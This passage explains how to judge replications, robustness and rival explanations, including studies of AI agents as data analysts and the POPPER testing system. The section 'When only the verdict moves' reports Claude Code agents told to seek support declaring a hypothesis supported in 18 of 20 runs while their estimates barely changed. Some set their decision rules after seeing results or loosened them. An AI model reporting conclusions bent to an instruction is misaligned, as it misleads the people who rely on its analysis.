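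The table adds the share of SCORE's papers that passed each rule. It also shows what happens if the replication finds the same r = 0.10 with only 100 people.

| Rule | SCORE papers that passed | Replication with 1,000 people | Replication with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | 49% | Pass | Fail |
| Replication estimate inside the original's interval | 39% | Pass | Pass |
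| Original estimate inside the replication's interval | 29% | Fail | Pass |
| Replication estimate inside the prediction interval | 51% | Pass | Pass |
| Small telescopes | 69% | Fail | Pass |
| Meta-analysis | 75% | Pass | Pass |
| Replication Bayes factor | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| Default Bayes factor | 35% | Fail or borderline | Fail |
| Sceptical p-value | 49% | Depends on the version | Fail |

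The smaller replication is much worse evidence, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.29, yet it passes two rules that the larger one fails. Under those rules, a replication fails only if its result clearly differs from the original or from some benchmark, and a small study can rarely show a clear difference. A researcher could therefore get a success by recruiting too few people.

### Which rule suits which purpose

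Significance in the same direction is a reasonable rule when a theory predicts only that an effect exists and which way it goes. But it doesn't account for the effect's size, so with enough participants, a correlation of 0.02 would count as a successful replication even if the original study had reported 0.50.

The interval rules suit a reader who needs to know the size of the effect, such as a ministry that budgeted for a programme based on the published estimate. But under these rules, a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect, and it passes easily if the original study is imprecise. If the original study had found r = 0.25 with 1,000 people instead of 100, its interval would have been 0.19 to 0.31 and the replication would have failed. The prediction interval is the best of the three for testing whether two studies agree, because it accounts for the error in both.

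The small telescopes method helps to judge whether the original study was good evidence. According to the abstract of *Small telescopes* (2015), it also separates failed replications that are too noisy to interpret from those that give evidence that the effect is too small for the original study to have detected.

Combining the original study and the replication in a meta-analysis gives the best single estimate when both are unbiased, but it is a poor test of an original result that was published because it was significant. Suppose a study of 100 people reports r = 0.40 and a replication with 200 people finds r = 0. The pooled estimate is still significant (p = .02), so the claim would count as replicated. The SCORE team suggests using such combined measures only when it is safe to assume no publication bias. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra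 and colleagues, 2024) used the method to predict the overall success of two large replication projects and found that it performed poorly.

The replication Bayes factor helps to choose between the original finding and no effect. The sceptical p-value combines the strength of both studies with a comparison of their effect sizes. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) confirms that a significant replication with a much smaller effect has only a low degree of success by this measure, as in the worked case.

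Simulations can show which rules are right most often, because the researcher knows whether the simulated effect is real. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021), in *How best to quantify replication success?*, found that Bayesian measures did slightly better than the others overall. Methods that pooled the studies did slightly better than those that evaluated single studies, except under extreme publication bias, when the pooling methods did worse. These differences are too small to settle which rule to use, and a team usually doesn't know how much publication bias affected the claim it is checking.

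People who judge replications without a set rule tend to rely on statistical significance. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the replicators' own verdicts correlated at 0.98 with whether the result was significant in the same direction, compared with a median correlation of 0.51 across all pairs of rules. Student replicators in psychology seem to have weighed more than one factor. *Eleven years of student replication projects* reports a correlation of only 0.36 between subjective scores and whether the replication effect fell inside the prediction interval. One cause of disagreement was that people tend to call a replication successful when the original effect was large and precise and the new one is smaller but clear, even though the new effect falls outside the interval.

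In the worked case, a sensible reading is that the correlation is probably positive but well below the published figure. This is consistent with a theory that predicts only a positive correlation, but the ministry should redo its budget with a much smaller effect.

### Three readings of a negative result

Suppose instead that the 1,000-person replication had found r = 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. There are three main explanations, and more than one may apply.

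The original result may have been a false positive, or selection may have inflated it so much that the true effect is small. Either is more likely if the original p-value was close to .05.

The replication may have been too weak to find the effect. Here the interval is narrow enough to rule out 0.25 and even 0.10, whereas an interval from −0.15 to 0.24 would have ruled out almost nothing, so a small sample cannot be the reason. But a narrow interval shows only that the study had enough participants. If the photograph in a political experiment never loaded, or the questionnaire measured trust badly, recruiting more participants would give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. The team therefore also needs the checks it planned, such as the share of participants who recognised the president.

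The third possibility is that both results are right, because the two studies differed in their participants, their setting or their procedure.

### Hidden moderators

A *moderator* is anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the age of the participants. Defenders of an original study often argue that the replication differed from it in a moderator nobody had recognised. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* makes this case for research on whether moving the eyes from side to side helps people remember words. It argues that a variable can differ between the two studies without anyone noticing, and that this can even produce opposite results. It also argues that the important variables in this case could have been identified beforehand from existing theories. Gollwitzer and Schwabe (2021), in *Context Dependency as a Predictor of Replicability*,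 suggest that context may account for many failed replications in at least some areas of psychology.

Small differences in method sometimes matter a good deal. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes how Molly Lewis and Michael Frank repeated a study of how people learn categories. The original effect was d = 1.49, and their first replication found 0.17. Over four more replications they removed minor differences from the original method, including how varied the example objects were. The last one found 0.71, about four times the first result but less than half the original effect.

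The main reply comes from projects in which many laboratories run the same study. If unnoticed differences between people and places often made effects appear and disappear, results should vary between laboratories more than chance alone would produce. Statisticians measure this extra variation with *tau*, the standard deviation of the true effects across sites.

*Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen findings replicated, and the median effect fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Tau, which measures how much an effect varies between sites, was above 0.20 for only one effect and at or slightly above 0.10 for nine others. Results depended more on which effect was tested than on where. Among the effects that were close to zero overall,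 only one varied significantly between sites, so there is little sign that the failed findings hold in some places and not others.

In *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen found similarly limited variation in 68 meta-analyses from 13 such projects. According to Tilburg University, they conclude that "effects vary across contexts" should not be the default explanation when studies disagree.

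McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, point out that large-scale replication projects standardise their procedures, which removes much of the variation they might otherwise detect, but that a non-trivial amount remains. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, argue that the variation Klein and colleagues found does have implications for failed replications. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* reports that Many Labs 2 had little power to detect differences between cultures, although a reanalysis with other measures of culture did not substantially change its conclusions.

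McShane's objection matters most for anyone planning a replication, because it limits what the multi-site evidence covers. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) found a median tau of 0.06 when laboratories used the same procedure on different populations, and 0.23 when researchers tested the same hypothesis on one population with different study designs. If the average effect is d = 0.20, a tau of 0.06 puts 95% of populations between 0.08 and 0.32. A tau of 0.23 puts 95% of designs between −0.25 and 0.65, and about one design in five would have an effect in the opposite direction. The 0.23 figure is much less certain, because it comes from 11 estimates in two papers.

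The hidden-moderator argument is weak when a replication followed the original procedure with different people, and much stronger when the replication changed the task or the measure. This is a good reason to keep the original materials where they still work, and to be cautious about failed replications that use archival data, where someone else designed the survey questions for another purpose.

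The usual rules assume that the true effect was identical in both studies, so they understate success when it was not. The analysis can instead allow true effects to vary. In the cancer biology project, Errington and colleagues recalculated three of their measures assuming that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.21. The results were similar, probably because the studies were so small that sampling error mattered more than this variation.

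A proposed moderator is a new claim that needs its own test. Someone who says the effect appears only in face-to-face experiments should predict its size there, then randomly assign people to take part face to face or online. If the effect appears only face to face, the original finding holds for that setting, but the general claim in the paper's abstract is wrong. If nobody can name the moderator, or a new one is proposed after each failure, appealing to moderators gives no reason to keep believing the original claim.

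### What a replication report should contain

Reasonable people will prefer different rules, so an automated report should let a reader apply another one without asking for the data. For most of the rules above this takes very little, namely the two estimates on a common scale, their standard errors and the sample sizes. For the worked case, with some details added for illustration, the core of the report would look like this:

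| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Focal claim and predicted direction | People who trust the president more also trust the government more (positive) |
| Original result, with its place in the paper | r = 0.25, 100 people, interval 0.06 to 0.43, p = .012, second table, first column |
| Replication result | r = 0.10, 1,000 people, interval 0.04 to 0.16, p = .002 |
| Rule registered in the plan | Same direction, two-sided p below .05 |
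| Deviations from the plan | Dropped 47 people who failed an attention check that the plan did not mention; with them included, r = 0.09 and the verdict is the same |
| Verdict from the registered script | Pass |
| Verdicts under other rules | Fails on the replication's interval and on small telescopes |

Studies often report effects in different units, and the report should show any conversion. SCORE turned most of its results into correlations. For a t-statistic, the formula is r = t ÷ √(t² + degrees of freedom), so t = 3.18 with 998 degrees of freedom becomes r = 0.10. The report should also keep the original units, such as euros or exam marks, because a reader may care about them.

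For each deviation, the report should state what changed, why, whether anyone had seen the results when the change was made, and what the result would have been under the preregistered plan. For every replication, SCORE listed deviations from the preregistration and differences from the original study in separate tables. Separate tables are useful because a departure from the plan raises the suspicion that someone chose the analysis to suit the result, while a departure from the original study raises the question of whether a hidden moderator affected the result.

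A fixed script should compute the verdict, and the team should register that script with the plan. An agent's reading of a result can change with the wording of its instructions, and even GPT-5 disagreed with the human verdict on about a quarter of the ReplicatorBench studies. The agent can still write the explanation, but the numbers in the text should come straight from the output files, as in SCORE's paper, where code inserted the statistics into a manuscript template.

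The script also needs a third possible output. If the team has decided that a correlation below 0.10 is too small to matter, the script could return "pass" when the result is significant in the predicted direction, "uninformative" when it isn't and the interval contains both zero and 0.10, and "fail" otherwise. The 100-person replication above would be uninformative, and the one that found r = 0.01 with 1,000 people would fail.

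The script can't detect a figure that was copied incorrectly. If the agent recorded the original sample as 1,000 people instead of 100, the original study's interval would narrow to 0.19–0.31, and a replication that had agreed with it would appear to contradict it. The table therefore lists where each original figure appears in the paper, and someone other than the agent that copied the figures should check them against the paper before the script runs.

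## Alternative analyses and alternative explanations

A claim can reproduce, contain no errors and even replicate, yet still depend on one way of analysing the data. Robustness checks test for this. A paper can also be wrong about what caused a solid result. To check the explanation, an agent accepts the result, proposes other causes and looks for a test that would distinguish between the possible causes.

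### A multiverse of eight analyses

Suppose a researcher has survey answers from many countries and wants to know whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The researcher could measure immigration as the share of residents who are immigrants (the stock) or as the yearly change in that share (the flow). The researcher must also choose which countries to include and whether to control for unemployment. Two options for each choice make eight possible analyses, and a *multiverse analysis*, like the one of the hurricane data, runs all of them.

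In these invented results, a negative number means that more immigration goes with less support. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.010, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Countries | Controls for unemployment | Stock | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 rich countries | Yes | −0.031* | 0.004 |
| 13 rich countries | No | −0.027* | 0.009 |
| All 31 countries | Yes | −0.012 | 0.006 |
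| All 31 countries | No | −0.022* | 0.011 |

The choice between stock and flow measures of immigration accounts for about 89% of the variation among the eight estimates, so asking whether the two measures test the same claim is more useful than arguing at length about which countries belong in the sample. People may react differently to a large, long-settled immigrant population than to a sudden rise in arrivals.

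A multiverse grows quickly, since ten choices with two options each make 1,024 analyses. It also covers only the choices that its author thought of. In a *many-analyst study*, independent researchers get the same data and question, and each chooses an analysis. This takes much more work, but it shows what other researchers would have done.

### What people find in the same data

SCORE tested robustness with a many-analyst study. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, led by Balazs Aczel, 457 researchers carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published claims, at least five for each claim. They had the original paper and data, and each reported one main result.

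| Reanalyses | Share |
|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original (Cohen's d) | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Same conclusion as the paper | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the paper, and for 80 claims more than half did. If every claim had the same 74% chance of support from each analyst, all five would support only about 22 claims. Some claims are therefore more robust than others, and a few reanalyses can help identify which ones.

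Effects tended to be smaller in the reanalyses, with a median d of 0.35, compared with 0.43 in the papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts may have leaned the other way. Conclusions held up better for experiments than for observational studies. The reanalysts were unanimous on nearly half of the experiments but on fewer than a third of the observational studies, which makes sense because an experimenter has fewer variables to choose from. The reanalysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference.

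These rates probably don't apply to the whole literature. Aczel's team dropped papers whose published result failed to reproduce, so the average paper may be less robust. The reanalysts had also read the original analysis, which could have biased their choices towards it, although researchers have an incentive to find something new. Some of the disagreements may come from mistakes in the reanalyses.

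Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, which removed one reason to prefer a striking result. Seventy-one teams submitted 1,253 models with usable estimates. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive and the rest not distinguishable from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some judged the stock and flow of immigrants separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable in 12.

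Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the estimates differed. They recorded 166 decisions that the teams had made, from the choice of countries to the type of regression, and analysed the 107 that at least three teams shared. These decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The teams' expertise and beliefs added at most 1.2%, which left about 95% unexplained. The teams' conclusions also varied in ways that their estimates did not fully explain. The share of a team's estimates that supported the hypothesis explained about a third of the variation in its conclusion, so teams with similar results often judged the hypothesis differently.

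Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks readers should not be too alarmed. The teams could use several measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, covering areas from jobs to housing, so they were testing several hypotheses, and it would be surprising if the results had not varied. Much of the variation was also within teams. The published study that the project started from had mostly failed to support the hypothesis, so Engzell suggests that the project may well count as a successful replication of that null result. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not trying to replicate earlier findings or find the best test.

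Engzell's point matters to anyone reading a multiverse analysis. If two analyses answer different questions, a difference between their results is a finding about the world and gives little evidence of how fragile the claim is. But many published hypotheses are as vague as this one, and readers rarely learn which version the authors tested.

### 150 agents and one trading question

Agents can do the work that makes these studies expensive. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US share fund between 2015 and 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. A study with the same design that used human finance researchers took an estimated 27 person-years of work.

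The agents disagreed mostly because they made a few choices differently. For trends in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Some agents counted the dollars traded and others the number of shares, and that choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. The fund's price rose a lot over the decade, so trading grew faster in dollars than in shares.

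Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report, which barely changed the spread of the estimates. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, mainly because they copied the analyses in those reports. Agreement among ten agents that have read one another's work is therefore little more evidence than one agent's result.

Gao and Xiao's second system applies this lesson to published papers. One agent lists the choices behind a result, and a separate agent removes the invalid options and decides how to calculate significance, before anyone has seen an estimate. A third agent runs the remaining analyses, and a fourth reviews the code. They ran 1,755 analyses on ten papers from a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. Most estimates had the same sign as the published result, but they were often no longer significant.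 For the main claims of six papers, fewer than one in five valid analyses were significant in the published direction.

That figure depends heavily on the agent that judged validity. For one paper, 77% of the analyses kept the published sign, but none was significant under the test the agent chose. For three papers, the agent rated the authors' main choice invalid. The agent may well have been right, but someone who knows the field should check such a judgement before calling a paper fragile.

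### Twenty runs each of Claude Code and Codex

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to agents. Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each worked through it 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and wrote a conclusion without human help. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams:

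| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Not distinguishable from zero | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

For both agents and people, the most common result was no clear effect. On most of the seven outcomes, Alizadeh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the agents' estimates and the human ones. The biggest exception was a combined scale of policy support, where both agents differed from the human teams. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues count a similar share of human teams as supporting it, 8 of 72, but Breznau and colleagues report a much higher share, 23 of 89 conclusions.

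None of the agents' models matched a human one on all 174 recorded decisions, so the agents did not simply copy the human analyses. Claude Code usually put stock and flow in the same regression, which none of the 342 human models did in its main analysis. Both agents explored fewer country samples than people did. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries from the earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Codex's models were also much more alike than the human ones.

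The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from people who had never heard of the project, because the agents could search the web and the human results had been public since 2022.

Alizadeh and colleagues also had the agents rebuild 72 published coefficients from the earlier study. With the original code, the agents matched every coefficient and z-score. With only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer of the results exactly, though they got the sign and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). The paper left out details such as how to handle 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the income data. Reasonable guesses about these details changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. Multiverse analyses rarely include choices this small, which may be one reason the recorded decisions explained so little of the variation among the human teams.

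### When only the verdict moves

In a third set of runs, the agents were instructed to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues had used similar wording in SocSci-Repro-Bench.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly negative | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
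| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed too little to rule out chance. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect. Codex barely changed on either measure, so this weakness may not affect all agents.

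Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that lacked a rule for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated such a rule, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. The only two runs that declared support were among the nine without a rule. Under the biased instructions, only eight plans stated a rule, and at least 10 of the other 12 runs declared support.

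But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Eighteen runs declared support, including at least six of the eight that stated a rule. Some of those rules were loose. In one run, the agent committed to a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates, significant or not, pointed in the predicted direction. In another, it used a looser count instead of the test its plan called for. Claude Code's conclusions quoted a rule from the plan in 10 of 20 neutral runs but only 2 of 20 biased ones.

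The plan's verdict script should therefore fix the step from estimates to verdict, and someone other than the agent should write it. The eight invented estimates show how much depends on this step:

| Rule for declaring the hypothesis supported | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any estimate is negative and significant | Supported (3 of 8 are) |
| The average estimate is negative | Supported (−0.008) |
| More than half of the estimates are negative and significant | Not supported |

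The "any" rule is the most dangerous because running more analyses makes it easier to satisfy. If immigration had no effect and the eight analyses were independent, at least one would give a significant negative estimate about 18% of the time. The real figure is lower because analyses of the same data overlap. The majority rule is safer, though it treats all eight analyses as equally good. If the researchers think stock is the right measure, they should say so in the plan and base the verdict on the four stock estimates.

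A hint about what the user believes had much less effect than an order to find support. In another set of runs, the instructions described the agents as social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Their average estimates barely changed, and the number of runs that found support rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Supportive instructions also made little difference to effect sizes in Holtdirk and colleagues' tests. Both results suggest that checkers should worry most about what agents write after they have the estimates, but the results come from only a few models.

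### Turning a rival explanation into a test

Even if every reasonable analysis gives the same estimate, the estimate may have a different cause from the one the paper proposes. An agent can list other possible causes in seconds, but the list is of little use until each one yields a prediction that the paper's explanation does not.

A study of the 73-team project makes a good example. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined 158 of the researchers, who worked in 71 teams. The abstract of the working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, says that teams of pro-immigration researchers reported more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams reported more negative ones. Borjas and Breznau's explanation is that researchers' views shaped how they designed their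 analyses. There are at least six other possibilities:

| Rival explanation | What may have happened | Prediction that differs from the original's | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | A researcher's discipline affects both political views and choice of method | Within one discipline, views don't predict estimates | Compare teams from the same discipline |
| Reverse causation | Researchers changed their views after seeing their results | Views recorded beforehand don't predict estimates | Use only answers given before the analysis |
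| Selection | Teams dropped out when their results contradicted their views | The link weakens when the missing teams are included | Run the analyses that those teams had planned |
| Measurement | The way the study coded views or estimates created the link | The link disappears under correct coding | Recode the variables from the raw data |
| Chance | A few teams happened to fit the pattern | New teams show no link | Repeat the project with new teams |
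| A different mechanism | Teams ran many models and submitted the ones they liked | The models in the teams' original plans show no link | Compare planned and submitted models |

Some of these tests need only existing information. The project asked researchers for their views on immigration policy before they analysed the data, so reverse causation is very unlikely. Selection is harder to rule out, because 88 teams completed the first questionnaire and only 73 finished.

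Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) tested the measurement explanation directly in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers, then found what they describe as a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the claim. When they corrected the error, the link was no longer statistically significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they constructed and weighted the estimates as an earlier paper on the same data had done. Borjas and Breznau have published a reply titled "A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking".

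The corrected result weakens the case for ideological bias but doesn't rule it out. With 71 teams, a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance. If four teams can change the result, the best next step is probably to test the claim on new teams.

A proper test of the confounding explanation would require randomly assigning political views to researchers, which nobody can do. Alizadeh and colleagues did something similar with agents by telling some of them to hold anti-immigration views. The agents' estimates did not change, so a stated belief alone does not seem to bias these agents. This is weak evidence about people, who hold their views for years and may have chosen their field because of them.

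An agent should write down what the original explanation and each rival predict before it runs a test. It should start with tests that take little work and separate several explanations at once. For example, comparing planned and submitted models would distinguish bias in design from selective reporting, and it needs no new data. If a rival makes the same predictions as the original for every feasible test, the agent can mention it in the report but shouldn't count it against the claim.

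### How POPPER adds up evidence

An agent that keeps running tests will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) describes POPPER, a system that lets an agent run tests one after another while limiting the risk of a false positive.

The user gives POPPER a broad hypothesis, such as that a certain gene regulates the production of an immune signal. The system starts from the null hypothesis that the gene has no such role. One agent works out something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test that could refute it. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data, so it can't pick a test because the data already favour it. A separate checker rejects tests that are not relevant enough, and another agent then runs the analysis and reports a p-value.

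POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. One conversion formula is:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A small p-value gives a large e-value, and any p-value above .25 gives an e-value below 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values together after each test and counts the hypothesis as supported once the product reaches a threshold, which is 20 for a 5% risk of a false positive.

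This works for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however they decide when to stop. If the null hypothesis is true, the total likewise has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can therefore look at the total after every test and decide whether to continue. Doing this with an ordinary p-value would inflate the false-positive rate.

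Suppose three tests give p-values of .05, .04 and .02:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .05 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | .04 | 2.50 | 5.59 |
| 3 | .02 | 3.54 | 19.8 |

All three results would conventionally count as significant, but the total falls just short of 20. A fourth test with a p-value of .24 or less would raise it above 20, while a p-value of .50 would lower it to about 14. This way of combining evidence is cautious. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, gives p = .0025 for the same three results, but it is valid only if the tests are independent and the researcher fixed their number in advance.

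Huang and colleagues accepted a 10% risk in their own experiments, so their threshold was 10. In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells release. The first test, on interactions between proteins, gave p = 1.0 and reduced the total to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes across tissues (p = .0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third test produced no result, and the later total implies that POPPER counted it as p = 1. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, gave p = .00047 and raised the total to about 31.

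### POPPER's error rates

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling columns in the data so that any real relationship disappeared. They used 86 published findings from six fields and two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate immune signals. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

| | Published findings | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
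|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (target: at most 10%) | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| True hypotheses supported | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| False positives without the relevance checker | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| False positives with Fisher's method | 31% | 26% | 17% |

POPPER's false positive rate stayed close to its target, although the guarantee holds only if the model runs the tests properly. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose to 23% on the published findings and 78% on the interleukin-2 genes. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the interleukin-2 task had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long.

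Shuffling a column removes both the relationship that the hypothesis describes and any relationship due to confounding. POPPER's false-positive rates in the shuffling test therefore include errors due to chance or bad tests, but not errors due to real correlations that have another cause. In the ZAP70 example, both the gene and interleukin-2 are associated with immune cells called T cells, so tissues with more T cells would show more of both even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. The second test would have given a low p-value either way, so it should not have counted as evidence that ZAP70 regulates anything.

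POPPER's name can also mislead, because the philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists should try to refute their own hypotheses, whereas POPPER's tests are designed to reject the null hypothesis that there is no relationship. A hypothesis that fails every test is treated as unsupported, not as false. To compare two explanations, a team could use one as the null hypothesis, as long as its predictions are definite enough to give a valid p-value.

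### How good agents' rival explanations are

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often agents propose the rival explanation that turns out to be correct. The closest evidence comes from POPPER's failures, which Huang and colleagues had a language model sort by cause before people inspected the results. About 28% came from poorly designed tests, 17% from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis, and 36%, the largest group, from misread p-values. The researchers also rated 90 of the proposed tests and judged 77% strongly relevant, while POPPER's checker accepted 85%.

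Some newer systems try to make the model propose more varied hypotheses. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), the instructions require the model to propose three distinct hypotheses at a time. At least two must differ in their basic form, and at most one may refine a hypothesis already under consideration. Every fifth round, the model can also bring back up to two discarded hypotheses, which the system fits again to all the current data. This is sensible because an early test may have eliminated an explanation by bad luck. A human team could apply the same rules to its own rival explanations.

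Judging hypotheses is a different skill from proposing them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses existing hypotheses relevant to cancer treatment design, along with models trained to estimate how probable a hypothesis is. It cautions that the models' judgements are imperfect and have not been thoroughly tested in other areas of life science. A well-calibrated model could help a team decide which rival explanations to test first, but it can't propose new ones.

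For now, someone who knows the field should check the agent's list for missing explanations, because many of the best rival explanations depend on details outside the data, such as a change in the law in the year of the survey.

### When the alternatives never run out

Agents make it very easy to cast doubt on a finding. Suppose a claim is true and each of 20 alternative analyses has a one-in-ten chance of losing significance. If the analyses were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them failed. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but a critic who wants to report only a failure will usually find one. The same is true of other ways to attack a result, such as removing single observations until the estimate changes.

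Weak alternative analyses are a problem even when the critic reports all of them, so a multiverse of eight good analyses is better evidence than one of 1,000 where half are bad. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites an argument by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that most multiverses don't justify their choice of alternatives, and that an uncurated one can become an analytic "black hole". For example, adding a poor measure of immigration to the grid adds estimates near zero, which makes a real effect look fragile.

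But a list of analysis choices that is too short hides uncertainty. Balaji and colleagues discuss *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), in which AI analysts with different assigned perspectives worked on the same data. The researchers sorted the analysts' choices using a fixed list of categories, but about a third of the 1,120 choices did not fit any of them, and at least one of those could change the conclusion. ForkSCOPE therefore has a language model extract the choices from the agents' code and reports, and people decide which are acceptable. Its viewer does not show how any single choice would change the result, so reviewers can't favour the options that give the answer they want.

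*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that contradictory results make it easy to claim that scientific knowledge is unreliable. It cites research suggesting that opponents of climate regulation have used this argument for years. Someone who wanted to discredit an inconvenient study could now have an agent produce dozens of alternative analyses in an afternoon. Claude Code's verdicts in the immigration experiment show how easily an instruction can determine an agent's conclusion.

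Preregistering the whole set of analyses makes it harder to choose them for their results, especially if the plan gives a reason for each one and the report includes them all. Each alternative should test the same claim as the original. The report should also distinguish an estimate that moved towards zero from one that stayed about the same but became less precise. If an alternative drops half the sample and the estimate goes from 0.20 to 0.19 while the standard error rises from 0.08 to 0.11, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level, but it hardly contradicts the claim.

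New data can sometimes help resolve a disagreement between analyses. Aczel's team gives the example of a study that supports a claim under one analysis but not another. If several replications show the same split, the choice of analysis probably reflects something real, such as a difference between the effects of stock and flow. If each analysis supports the claim in some replications but not others, with no pattern, the original disagreement was probably noise. Running the same small set of analyses on every replication takes an agent very little work.
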